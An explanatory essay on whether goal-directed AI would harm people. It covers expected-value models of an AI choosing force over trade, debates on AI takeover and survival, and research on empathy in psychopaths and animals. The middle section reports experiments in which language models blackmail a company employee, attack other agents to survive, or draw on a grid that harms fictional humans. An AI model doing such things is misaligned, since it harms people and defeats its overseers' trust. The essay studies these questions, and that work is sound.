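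Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it still has. This seems right if rationality only requires agents to take the means to their current ends. But Bostrom's paperclip maximiser judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the dangerous version of the argument. For an expected-score maximiser, the account is at least easy to state, since an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected score.

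### When trade gives way to force

Suppose the mill can gain 100 units of its objective by trading with the townspeople, or it can displace them and take everything they have, which gains 1,000 units with probability p and otherwise nothing. Displacement has an expected value of 1,000p units, so the mill will displace them when p exceeds 0.1.

At p = 0.05, the agent expects 50 from force and 100 from trade, so it is an entirely reliable trading partner. A few years later, it has better machines and p has risen to 0.15, so it expects 150 from force and prefers it to trade. Its goal hasn't changed and it bears nobody any malice. From a long record of fair dealing, the townspeople could have inferred that p was too low for force to be worthwhile, but very little about whether the agent cared what happened to them.

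Now give the agent some concern. Let displacement be certain to succeed, so p = 1, and let it cost the people 2,000 units of welfare. Let w be the weight the agent gives their welfare, so that one unit of welfare counts as much as w units of output. Trade is still worth 100, and displacement is worth 1,000 − 2,000w. The agent keeps the peace only if

100 > 1,000 − 2,000w, which means w > 0.45.

An agent with w = 0.3 displaces them despite its concern.

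The agent could have a third option, which is to displace the people but spare them the loss, perhaps by building them an equally good town elsewhere. If this uses 1 unit, the option is worth 999. It beats trade whatever w is, and it beats harmful displacement when 2,000w is greater than 1, or w > 0.0005. A weight almost a thousand times smaller is now enough to protect people's welfare, but not their control over their town, which they lose under both kinds of displacement.

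The result depends heavily on how many units the agent must give up to spare the townspeople. If that number is c, the agent spares them when the weight w exceeds c/2,000. The required weight is 0.05 when c is 100 and 0.45 when c is 900, at which point sparing the townspeople yields no more than trading with them.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, have debated a much larger version of this case. Christiano argues that an AI with the resources of a solar system or more could keep humanity alive and comfortable with a tiny fraction of them. It would only need to give a very small weight to what existing people want, even if it didn't share human values in general, and he thinks it plausible that a trained system would give them that much weight. His claim is about whether people would survive a takeover, and he does not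 think their survival would make a takeover acceptable.

Soares doubts that the small weight would fall on the right thing. An agent could care slightly about many things related to people, and the easiest way to satisfy most of these concerns would not involve humans living as they wish. For instance, an agent that cared a little about preserving a record of humanity could be satisfied with a good archive. In the formula above, w would then multiply some quantity other than welfare, and no value of w would save the town. This objection is hard to dismiss for an agent that can reshape whatever it cares about. It is weaker if the agent's concern comes from training on how people want others to treat them, since the agent might then care about roughly the right thing, even if only very slightly.

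A strict paperclip maximiser falls outside this dispute because its w is exactly zero, which is below every threshold. The dispute is about systems that get their aims from training and may have several half-formed ones.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare power-seeking AI to nation-states. A state that seeks power does not necessarily obliterate its competitors, partly, they suggest, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI that wanted power to some extent might likewise want it too little to seek human extinction. The example is ambiguous, though, since states also hold back because their neighbours have armies and war interrupts trade, and neither reason would apply to an agent that could win easily.

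### The case for trade and legal rights

If an AI's concern for people is unreliable, people could instead try to make peace benefit both sides. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have argued for giving advanced AI systems some private-law rights, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue over broken ones. They think that without such rights humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. People can shut down or retrain an AI at will, so it has little to gain from waiting, and people who know this have a reason to act early. Enforceable contracts would let both sides benefit from many small exchanges, which each could lose by attacking.

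The mill example shows how far rights could deter the agent from displacing people. Suppose the townspeople honour their bargains with probability q. Trade is then worth 100q to the agent, and the agent attempts displacement when p exceeds q/10. If people cheat it four times in five, q is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.02. Perfectly reliable contracts raise the threshold to 0.1, and it can rise further only if trade becomes more profitable or displacement less so.

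Repeated trade may also give the agent a reason not to displace people. Suppose it gains 100 units a year from trade, while displacement would bring a one-time gain of 1,000. If the agent doesn't discount the future, trade is better for it as long as the relationship lasts more than ten years. But an agent that seized the town would presumably keep the ore and the power station, which would go on producing. If displacement brings in 1,000 units every year, it is better for the agent than trade however long the relationship lasts.

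Economists often point out that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. This shows only that trade is better than no contact, so the stronger party might still gain more by taking the other's land. The case for rights is therefore strongest for systems of roughly human ability, which need human cooperation and could lose a fight. It weakens as p approaches 1, where the agent's treatment of people depends on w alone.

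### Experiments in which the goal conflicts with people

Nobody has built a pure single-goal optimiser of the kind these arguments describe. Researchers have instead given language models a goal in a written instruction, put them in situations where people stood in the way of that goal, and recorded what the models did.

The best-known example is the agentic misalignment study that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. Language models played AI assistants with access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that someone at the company was having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) cites blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent from the study.

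Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn against reading too much into such results in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", observers took it as evidence of grammar. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming repeat several of the same faults: they rely too much on anecdotes, often lack a hypothesis or a control condition, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their findings in language that assumes the AI has beliefs and intentions.

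Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail scenario, according to the study's own supplementary materials, closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It therefore showed that models can produce blackmail, but it gave little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. A model that blackmails in this setup may simply be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in a formally similar way without alarming anybody. They also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage doesn't show how he behaves at home.

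The comparison to an actor is a fair warning about motives, but it offers limited reassurance about consequences. If a model with access to real email blackmails someone at a real company while playing a role, that person is no better off. Researchers would still need to know which real situations trigger the role-playing.

In 2026, Cooper and Velásquez reran the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. They tested four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with two styles of prompt, running each combination three times, for a total of 48 runs. No model took the harmful action. They think the most likely explanation is that the scenarios had been public long enough for developers to train models to refuse them, so harder and less familiar tests would be needed. The sample is also small. Even if all four models had the same underlying rate of blackmail, that rate could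 be as high as about 12 per cent and still be compatible with no cases in 24 runs. In all twelve blackmail runs with the longer style of prompt, the model reached its length limit before completing a decision, although its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a survival simulation in which two agents ran short of energy and each could attack the other or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages fit five attacks in six trials under the first prompt and one in six under the second. The other four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked under either prompt. The victims were other artificial agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a model would treat people.

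*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation, DECIDE-SIM, in which AI agents can harm fictional humans. Four copies of one model try to survive for 13 turns, each of which uses up a unit of power. The agents can draw on a shared battery, transfer power to one another, or tap a forbidden grid for 10 units at a time. They are warned in the prompt that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that tapping it does direct harm to humans. In the scarce-power condition, all four can still survive by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. In the other two conditions, they start with enough power to last the whole game.

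Across 570 runs with 11 models, the models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B hardly ever tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run under scarcity, about 60 per cent of the turns available to the four agents, and 19.7 times when power was most plentiful. Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped it on 47 per cent of turns when power was plentiful and 69 per cent when it was scarce. Almost no agent in the standard runs gave power to another.

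The rise in tapping when power was scarce fits the idea that people's interests lose out when the goal becomes harder to reach. Tapping when power was plentiful fits it much less well. The models already had enough power to survive the 13 turns, so tapping the grid harmed people in the story without serving the goal they had been given. A competent optimiser with only that goal would have left the hospitals alone in that condition, even with no concern for people.

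Mohammadi and Yavari also told agents that they felt strong guilt and an impulse to put things right after tapping the grid, and that they felt satisfied after cooperative acts. With both kinds of message, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate under scarcity fell from 69 to 15 per cent. A strict optimiser would have ignored such messages unless they bore on its objective. The drop suggests that the models' behaviour depended on how the text described their situation, not on one fixed goal.

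*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of control condition whose absence Summerfield's group criticised. A model acts as a manager with an operational goal, such as maximising a farm's crop yield, and chooses between two options. One achieves the goal but harms some of the people affected, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers. The other harms nobody but performs worse. In the control scenarios, the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. There are 1,428 scenarios of harm to people and 1,012 of harm to objects. Simhi's team also repeated the test with an added instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters". The table gives percentages for six of the eight model configurations.

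| Model | Chose the option harmless to people | Put the goal ahead of objects | Chose the option harmless to people after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7 | 98 | 1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21 | 97 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 97 | 9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56 | 85 | 1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87 | 44 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 13 | 90 |

Claude Sonnet 4 almost never harmed people, but in the control scenarios it usually gave up its goal to protect furniture as well, so much of its caution may have been a general aversion to anything described as damage. GPT-4o sacrificed objects almost every time and people only a little over half the time, so it behaved as if human welfare had some weight, though often not enough. All the models became more cautious when the harmful option affected 15 per cent of people instead of 5 per cent, and several became less cautious when the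 benefit was larger. The mill agent with a moderate w would respond the same way. For Gemini and the Qwen models at least, the added instruction had almost the same effect as setting w to zero.

The test forces a choice between two options, so a model can't look for a way to spare people that barely hinders its goal, which mattered a great deal in the mill example. The goal also comes from the prompt, so a model that makes a harmful choice may just be following instructions. But ignorance of the harm does not explain the harmful choices. Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful to humans, on a scale where 1 meant that the goal-serving option was much worse and 4 was neutral. People's ratings averaged 2.14, and the models' averages ranged from 1.07 to 2.99. Qwen-3-8B, which averaged 1.07, judged the harmful options more severely than people did, yet it chose them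 over the harmless ones 93 per cent of the time.

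## Understanding people without feeling for them

Recognising that an injury is bad for a farm worker, as Qwen-3-8B did, takes very little insight into him. Predicting what a particular person will do over weeks or months takes far more, and perhaps nobody could do it without feeling some of what that person feels. If so, a very capable optimiser would have to acquire some affective sharing to predict people well.

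### Two accounts of mind-reading

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people work out one another's thoughts. According to the *simulation* account, we use our own minds as models of other people's. The man watching the woman with the hurt back pretends that his own back hurts and that he wants nobody to know. He uses his ordinary decision-making to work out what he would do in that situation, without acting on the result. He finds that he would make an excuse about the boxes, so he predicts that she will too. He can do this without knowing how minds work because his own works much like hers.

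According to the *theory* account, he reasons about her roughly as a mechanic reasons about an engine. He has learned that people with bad backs often prefer to stand, and that people who hide an injury avoid tasks that would expose it. He sees her standing while the others sit, and infers that she is hiding a bad back and will avoid such tasks.

A simulator tends to attribute some of his own traits to the other person, so a man who loves attention might predict that she would welcome a fuss. A theorist goes wrong when his generalisations don't cover the case. Most people probably use both methods, depending on how similar the other person is to them and how much they know about her.

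Neither account implies that prediction always requires feeling. A chess player can simulate her opponent's reasoning without emotion. Simulation is most closely connected with feeling when someone simulates an emotion, because a person who predicts another's fear by imagining himself in the same situation may become slightly afraid. So if simulation were the only good way to predict emotional creatures, understanding them would tend to involve sharing some of their feelings.

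### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Sympathetic Minds*, a 2009 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky accepts the simulation account for humans and denies that it extends to machines. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A brain is too complicated for a person to understand from scratch, in the way we understand gravity or a car. Nobody would think of good enough hypotheses in a lifetime.
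2. Each of us does own something very similar to the brain we want to predict. We can force it to behave like the other brain and use the result as a prediction.
3. Humans are stuck with this method because they can't rewire themselves. Someone in a dark room can't lend her visual cortex to her hearing until the lights come back on.
4. A program can move its computing resources around freely. It can build a separate model of a person, using different algorithms if those work better, and keep the contents out of its own state.
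5. So a machine can predict people without entering states like theirs.

A paperclip maximiser that still depended on humans would model how they react to different treatment and do whatever made them well disposed towards it. It might smile when it made paperclips, because people respond well to smiles. Yudkowsky suggests that readers picture themselves as such an agent would see them, as a useful machine with levers, something like a woodsaw. Some levers produce coins and others might fire a bullet. The machine has a persistent internal state, so the levers have to be pulled in the right order, but the agent sees nothing essentially mental about it.

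The first step is too strong, since people can predict others whose minds differ a good deal from their own, partly by using theory. But weakening it strengthens the conclusion. If humans can make some predictions without simulation, a machine with more memory and data could presumably make more.

A bigger weakness of the fourth step is that building a separate model of another mind takes data and computing power. A commenter on a post by Millidge argues that an agent without huge amounts of both would model other agents by reusing its own world model with small corrections. Yudkowsky shows that a machine could keep its model of a person separate, but he doesn't show that training would produce such a machine.

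An agent that did use itself to model others might share some of what it modelled. The LessWrong comment *I expected quite different argument for empathy* suggests that this spillover would be greatest in someone like a kidnap victim, who has to model her captor all day to survive. Failing to simulate a person with no power has almost no consequences for the agent. If that is right, an AI that developed empathy in this way would share less of what people feel as they became less able to affect it.

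### AIXI and a pair of hungry agents

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer could run exactly. It considers every program that might be generating its observations and gives each a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It lowers the weight of programs that predict badly, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs by weight.

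Suppose AIXI is watching the woman in the meeting. One program models her as a simple mechanism that smiles when someone speaks to her. Another is 10 bits longer because it includes a hidden pain and a wish to conceal it. (A realistic difference would be much larger.) The simple program starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If the longer program gives each thing she does twice the probability that the simple one gives it, the two have equal weight after 10 observations, and after 20 the longer one has 1,024 times the weight. AIXI then represents her pain, but only because doing so improves its predictions, and the pain will affect what AIXI does only if it affects the reward.

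Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, writes that AIXI should have "a very sophisticated theory of mind and mentalizing capability, but zero empathy", although his own theory is that empathy arises readily in agents with learned reward models. He expects mentalising to emerge in any world model with enough capacity and data, because other agents' mental states are so useful for predicting what happens next. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never needs to save effort by reusing a model of itself to understand others. The example shows that an agent could in principle understand others without caring about them, but not how often this would happen in machines that could realistically be built.

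Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested the separation in very small learning agents. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a Partner who has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. If either agent goes 10 steps without recovering, the episode ends. The Possessor earns reward for reducing its drive D, which measures how far its needs are from being met. In some conditions, D includes the Partner's need:

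D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

If low energy counts as a drive of 1 and high energy as 0, feeding a hungry Partner reduces D by 0.5 when the two agents are coupled and doesn't change D when they aren't.

| The Possessor | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's need counts in its drive | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
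| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry |

Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to carry food along a line or across a field, and again found no helping without coupling. Information about the Partner's hunger made help better aimed but didn't produce it on its own. They call the coupling affective empathy, but a weight of 0.5 on someone else's need is at least as close to concern, and it isn't obvious that these agents feel anything. The experiment therefore supports the view that understanding needs something else before it leads to help, but doesn't show that this has to be a feeling.

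Researchers who want to build a helpful AI often deliberately design it to act on others' preferences. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that infer what others prefer from a model of how those others see the world. The design also requires the agents to act to fulfil those preferences, though they could do all of the inferring without this requirement.

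### Mirror neurons

Yudkowsky traces human sympathy to *mirror neurons*, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Researchers have recorded them directly in monkeys, and in 2009 Yudkowsky could already cite consistent evidence from human brain scans.

There is strong evidence that mirror neurons exist, but much weaker evidence that they explain empathy. A cell that responds both to lifting a finger and to seeing a finger lifted shows that the brain groups the two events together. It doesn't show that the observer knows why the other animal lifted its finger, or cares. Brain scans are weaker evidence still, because a scanner measures the combined activity of many cells. A region that responds to one's own pain and to other people's could contain separate cells for each.

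Millidge thinks we should expect mirror neurons in a system that learns a general-purpose world model. Such a system learns the idea of an action independently of who performs it, much as a vision system learns to recognise a cup wherever it appears in a picture. Yoshida and Man still describe the role of mirror neurons in recognising emotion as a hypothesis. The part of the early claim that survives is that brains use some of the same machinery to represent oneself and others. Whether this shared machinery makes someone wince at another person's pain, or help them, depends on what else it is connected to.

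### Pearce's objection

The philosopher David Pearce denies that a mind could fully understand suffering and remain unmoved. In a long exchange with Yudkowsky on LessWrong, where he posts as davidpearce, he wrote that "even a paperclipper cannot be indifferent to the experience of agony". His argument has four parts:

1. A superintelligence represents the world accurately, and what agony feels like is part of the world.
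2. To represent that feeling accurately, a mind has to undergo something like it.
3. Agony is disturbing by its nature, so any mind that undergoes it wants it to stop.
4. The fact that agony is happening to somebody else is no reason to discount it.

Pearce supports the last part with a comparison. Jane knows that she will badly want to be free of a hangover tomorrow, but tonight her wish for another drink is more vivid, and she gives in to it. He thinks she makes the same mistake if she eats a burger, because the cow's wish not to have its throat slit was much stronger than her wish for the burger. In both cases the weaker preference wins only because she has easier access to it. He also appeals to mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. He says they could not run a slaughterhouse or a death camp.

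Yudkowsky replied that representing pain as pain is different from having it. An agent could know how the woman's pain works in her brain, how much she would give to be rid of it, and why she finds it so hard to describe. It could predict everything she does as a result, all without running the pain in the part of itself that makes decisions. He added that if understanding a motive meant being moved by it, Pearce couldn't understand a paperclip maximiser without wanting paperclips himself.

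Another participant objected that a detailed enough model of a suffering person would also suffer, so part of the maximiser would feel pain. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely. But the maximiser would have no reason to avoid creating such models, and their suffering would not influence its choices. If he is right, an agent with no concern for others could still contain feelings, and this would make the agent worse.

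Pearce's second and third claims are both open to dispute. The philosopher David Lewis described a "mad pain" that feels like ordinary pain but has none of its usual effects on behaviour, though some philosophers would deny that this is pain. Pearce himself said that certain drugs can produce bliss without desire, and if pleasure can exist without motivation, pain might too.

Even if both claims are true, they aren't enough for Pearce's argument. An agent that shared the woman's agony would want its own agony to stop, and it could stop it by no longer modelling her, just as the man who winces can leave the room. To show that the agent would want *her* agony to stop, Pearce also needs the claim that it shouldn't discount pain in another body. That is a claim about what reason or morality requires, and an agent could know every fact about how pain feels without accepting it.

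### The torturer who understands his victim

An interrogator might know which threat will frighten a prisoner most, how long she can hold out, and when a small kindness will break her. On Yudkowsky's view, he simply predicts well and doesn't sympathise. The case is a problem for Pearce, who answers that the interrogator has misrepresented his victim. If he enjoys her panic, natural opioids in his brain are adding pleasure to his representation of it, and panic is not pleasant. Pearce gives the same account of a masochist who is aroused by a video of real abuse.

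This explanation puts the error in the wrong place. A sadist's pleasure usually depends on judging the victim's experience correctly. A commenter on Millidge's post imagines that Alice has stolen his kettle, and says he would be glad if she burned her fingers on it, even if she was alone and he never saw her again. He hates swimming, but if Alice loves it, he wouldn't be glad to hear that she had gone. His pleasure depends on what the experience is like for Alice. The interrogator may also feel nothing, and then no pleasure distorts his view of the prisoner.

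Pearce concedes that a psychopath can often predict other people better than they can predict themselves, and can know that his victims suffer. He could still say that the unfeeling interrogator's understanding is incomplete. But a paperclip maximiser needs only the kind of understanding that lets it predict people. If the interrogator can break the prisoner without a fuller kind, the maximiser can do without it too.

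The interrogator is not a perfect example for Yudkowsky either, because he may have learned to read people through feelings that he later suppressed. Currie's *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* describes psychological accounts in which children first become emotionally sensitive to others and later build reflective understanding on that sensitivity. Without it, we would supposedly be like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, forever wondering why others feel what they say they feel. Somebody whose emotional response to others was weak from childhood would be a better test.

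### What psychopathy shows

Psychopathy comes closest to that test. Its features include callousness, shallow emotion, lack of guilt, antisocial behaviour and impulsivity. Similar traits appear in children, according to the review *The anatomy of empathy*. Clinicians usually measure psychopathy in adults with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has two main parts. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as manipulativeness and lack of remorse, and factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life.

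*Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* recounts that early descriptions of psychopathy contained an "emotion paradox", in which psychopathic people seemed to understand emotional information but not to use it to guide their behaviour. The psychologist James Blair developed a similar view, that psychopathic people largely retain cognitive empathy but have a weaker emotional response to other people's distress.

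One way to test whether people with psychopathy can still understand others' feelings is to show prisoners photographs of people's eyes and ask what each person is feeling. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* reports a correlation of 0.087 (p = 0.215) between psychopathy and scores on this test. More psychopathic prisoners tended to score slightly better, but this could easily be due to chance. The two figures imply a sample of about 200, which makes the result hard to reconcile with a negative correlation much stronger than −0.05. The result fits Blair's view well, but naming an expression is only a small part of understanding someone.

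The results of larger reviews are less clear. Campos, Pasion and colleagues, in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury*, a 2025 meta-analysis, is a useful comparison, although its figures come from self-reports. The table shows how far each group's average falls below that of its comparison group, in standard deviations.

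| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People higher in psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial groups | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| People with acquired brain injury | −0.68 | −0.43 |

A gap of 0.40 means that the average person in the psychopathy group scores below about 66 per cent of the comparison group on affective empathy. The figure for cognitive empathy is about 59 per cent, so the two groups overlap heavily on both measures. Antisocial groups show the reverse pattern, with the larger gap in cognitive empathy. Much of the harm that antisocial people do may therefore come more from misreading others than from understanding them without feeling for them.

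*Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (2026) reports a similar split within psychopathy. Factor 1 covers the manipulative, remorseless traits that make people compare psychopaths to paperclip maximisers. Once the researchers separated the two kinds of empathy, factor 1 was associated with low empathic concern, and factor 2 with a low tendency to take other people's perspective.

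The apparent cognitive deficit may also depend partly on how researchers measure it. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026), people with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy much lower, with a correlation of −0.55 after adjustment for age and gender. On a performance test of cognitive empathy, the correlation was −0.04. Questionnaires tend to ask whether people usually consider others' points of view, so a low score can mean that someone doesn't bother. This would affect reviews that rely on questionnaires, such as *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022), which found correlations with psychopathy of −0.29 for empathic concern and −0.22 for perspective taking among 15,016 participants. But in a brain-imaging task where people had to work out someone else's emotion, those with higher psychopathy scores were less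 accurate for fear, happiness and sadness.

### When researchers ask for empathy

Most early imaging studies recorded psychopathic people's brain activity while they passively looked at pictures. As *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) points out, such studies can show that psychopathic people don't respond normally, but not that they can't.

Harma Meffert and colleagues tested the difference in 2013 with 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes their film clips, in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Participants first watched the clips as they would a favourite film, then watched them with an instruction to feel with the people on screen. Finally, they received similar touches themselves so that the researchers could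 find the brain regions involved in feeling them.

During ordinary viewing, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the controls. The difference shrank markedly under instruction. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people produce this kind of response less spontaneously but can produce it fairly normally on purpose, so psychopathy is not a simple incapacity for it.

The sample was small, and activity in a brain region is not the same as a shared feeling, so *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative. The researchers also didn't test whether the offenders behaved more kindly after the instruction. Being able to share feelings at will might not make someone kinder, since an interrogator who could share a prisoner's fear might use that ability to question her more effectively.

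*Reply* (Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola, 2014), a letter about the study, discusses evidence that autistic people, like people with psychopathy, can show relatively normal responses under instruction and unusual ones without it. Autism is not a disorder of callousness, so a weak spontaneous brain response isn't enough to tell whether someone cares about others.

*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) reports a less hopeful result. Even when participants explicitly imagined somebody else in pain, those with higher factor 1 scores showed a weaker response in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), a plain-language account of an experiment of this kind, adds that people high in psychopathy responded most in empathy-related regions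 when they imagined the pain as their own. They could evidently represent pain vividly, but they responded less when it was someone else's. Imagining another person's pain may be a different task from trying to feel with them, which could explain why the instruction seemed to help more in Meffert's experiment.

In the most psychopathic participants, factor 1 scores also predicted the response of the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, while they imagined others in pain. This region responds to many things besides pleasure, so the finding doesn't establish that they enjoyed imagining the pain or were sadists like those in Pearce's example.

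### How far the comparison goes

Psychopathic people differ from a paperclip maximiser in more than their degree of empathy. They are often impulsive, whereas the maximiser never accepts fewer paperclips in exchange for short-term excitement. Burghart and Mier also found that psychopathy is correlated with alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings (r = 0.21). So psychopathic people may feel little for others partly because their emotions in general are shallow or unclear to them.

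He also has a human brain and grew up among humans. Even if he shares little of what others feel, he has been afraid and in pain himself, and can draw on that when he simulates someone. A machine might have no such experience and would have to rely on theory or on a separate model, which is one reason researchers give theory-of-mind tests to language models. No group in the human studies had intact understanding and no affective response at all. The studies show that affective sharing can be reduced more than understanding. This is evidence against the idea that people need a full emotional response to others to understand them, but it leaves open whether a mind that had never felt anything could learn to understand them as well.

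## How much cognitive complexity empathy needs

The studies of psychopathy compare people, whose brains are all highly complex. Animal brains vary more in complexity, so comparing species can help show which parts of empathy need a complex mind. Species with very different brains share distress, help one another and sometimes work out what another needs.

### The perception-action model

In *Empathy: Its Ultimate and Proximate Bases* (2002), the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed the *perception-action model*. In this model, when an animal pays attention to another's state, its brain automatically activates its own representations of that state and of the situation. These representations set off matching bodily responses, unless something inhibits those responses. For example, a monkey that sees another flinch partly activates the representations it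 would use to flinch.

This mechanism requires very little. The observer must be capable of the state, able to detect signs of it in others, and have a link between the two. It doesn't have to know that the other animal has a mind, or that the fear it now feels came from that animal.

De Waal later compared empathy to a Russian doll, with this mechanism at the centre and more demanding abilities around it.

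| Layer | What the animal does | What the layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Becomes distressed when another is distressed | A state of its own, linked to signs of that state in others |
| Consolation | Approaches and soothes the other | A distinction between its own distress and the other's |
| Perspective-taking | Gives help that fits the other's problem | A model of the other's situation |

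De Waal holds that the outer layers evolved from the inner ones and still depend on them. His claim is about how animals evolved, and engineers could build the layers of a machine in a different order. AIXI, the ideal agent that models other minds only to predict them, would have much of the outer layer but lack the innermost one. A paperclip maximiser might likewise fail to share anyone's pain because it has no state like pain, however complex it is otherwise.

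### Sharing distress takes very little understanding

In *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice* (2006), Dale Langford and colleagues injected mice with dilute acetic acid, which gives them a stomach ache and makes them writhe. A mouse writhed more if the cagemate beside it was also in pain than if the cagemate was comfortable. Strangers did not have this effect on each other. The effect disappeared when a barrier blocked the mice's view, but persisted in mice that could not hear or could not smell. Mice that watched a cagemate writhe also pulled their paws away from a heat source sooner. This suggests that they were not just copying movements, since the heat caused a different kind of pain in a different part of the body.

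Recordings from single cells give firmer evidence of shared machinery than brain scans do. Maria Carrillo and colleagues reported in 2019 that some cells in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain and emotion, responded both when the rat felt pain and when it saw another rat receive shocks. When the researchers deactivated the region, rats froze less when they saw another rat being shocked. These findings are close to what the perception-action model predicts.

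Fear also spreads between fish. For their 2023 paper, *Evolutionarily Conserved Role of Oxytocin in Social Fear Contagion in Zebrafish*, Kyriacos Kareklas, Ibukun Akinrinade and colleagues let zebrafish watch another fish react to a chemical that injured skin releases, which the watchers could not smell. They found that ordinary fish copied the distressed behaviour. Fish without a working gene for oxytocin, a hormone that also influences social behaviour in mammals, did not, but injecting them with oxytocin restored the response. Zebrafish have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, so this kind of contagion doesn't need one.

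None of this shows that the fish or mice care about each other. A fish that becomes frightened when its neighbour does gets early warning of a predator, which would be useful even if the fish gave no weight to its neighbour's survival.

### Why helping is hard to interpret

Helping looks like better evidence of concern. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena for an hour a day over twelve days, with its cagemate shut in a narrow tube whose door opened only from outside. Of 30 rats with a trapped cagemate, 23 learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions such as an empty tube or a toy rat. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, the free rats typically opened both tubes and left the other rat about one and a half chips on average.

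In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that the rats opened the door because they wanted company. In their experiment, opening the door at first released the trapped rat only into a separate compartment, and the free rats did not learn to release it reliably. They did learn once opening the door let the two rats meet. Ben-Ami Bartal's group had found that rats kept opening the door when it didn't lead to contact, but rats that have already learned to open a door may continue out of habit.

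Later experiments suggest that wanting company doesn't fully explain why rats help each other. Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel reported in 2020 that rats learned to release another rat from a chamber of water even when the two couldn't meet afterwards. In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly stopped freeing their cagemates. This suggests that rats help partly because they catch the other's distress. The result also fits personal distress, because a rat could free its cagemate mainly to make itself feel better.

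Rats are also selective about whom they help. In a 2014 study by the same group, rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised among another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. The rats had similar brains, so the difference in whom they helped came from experience.

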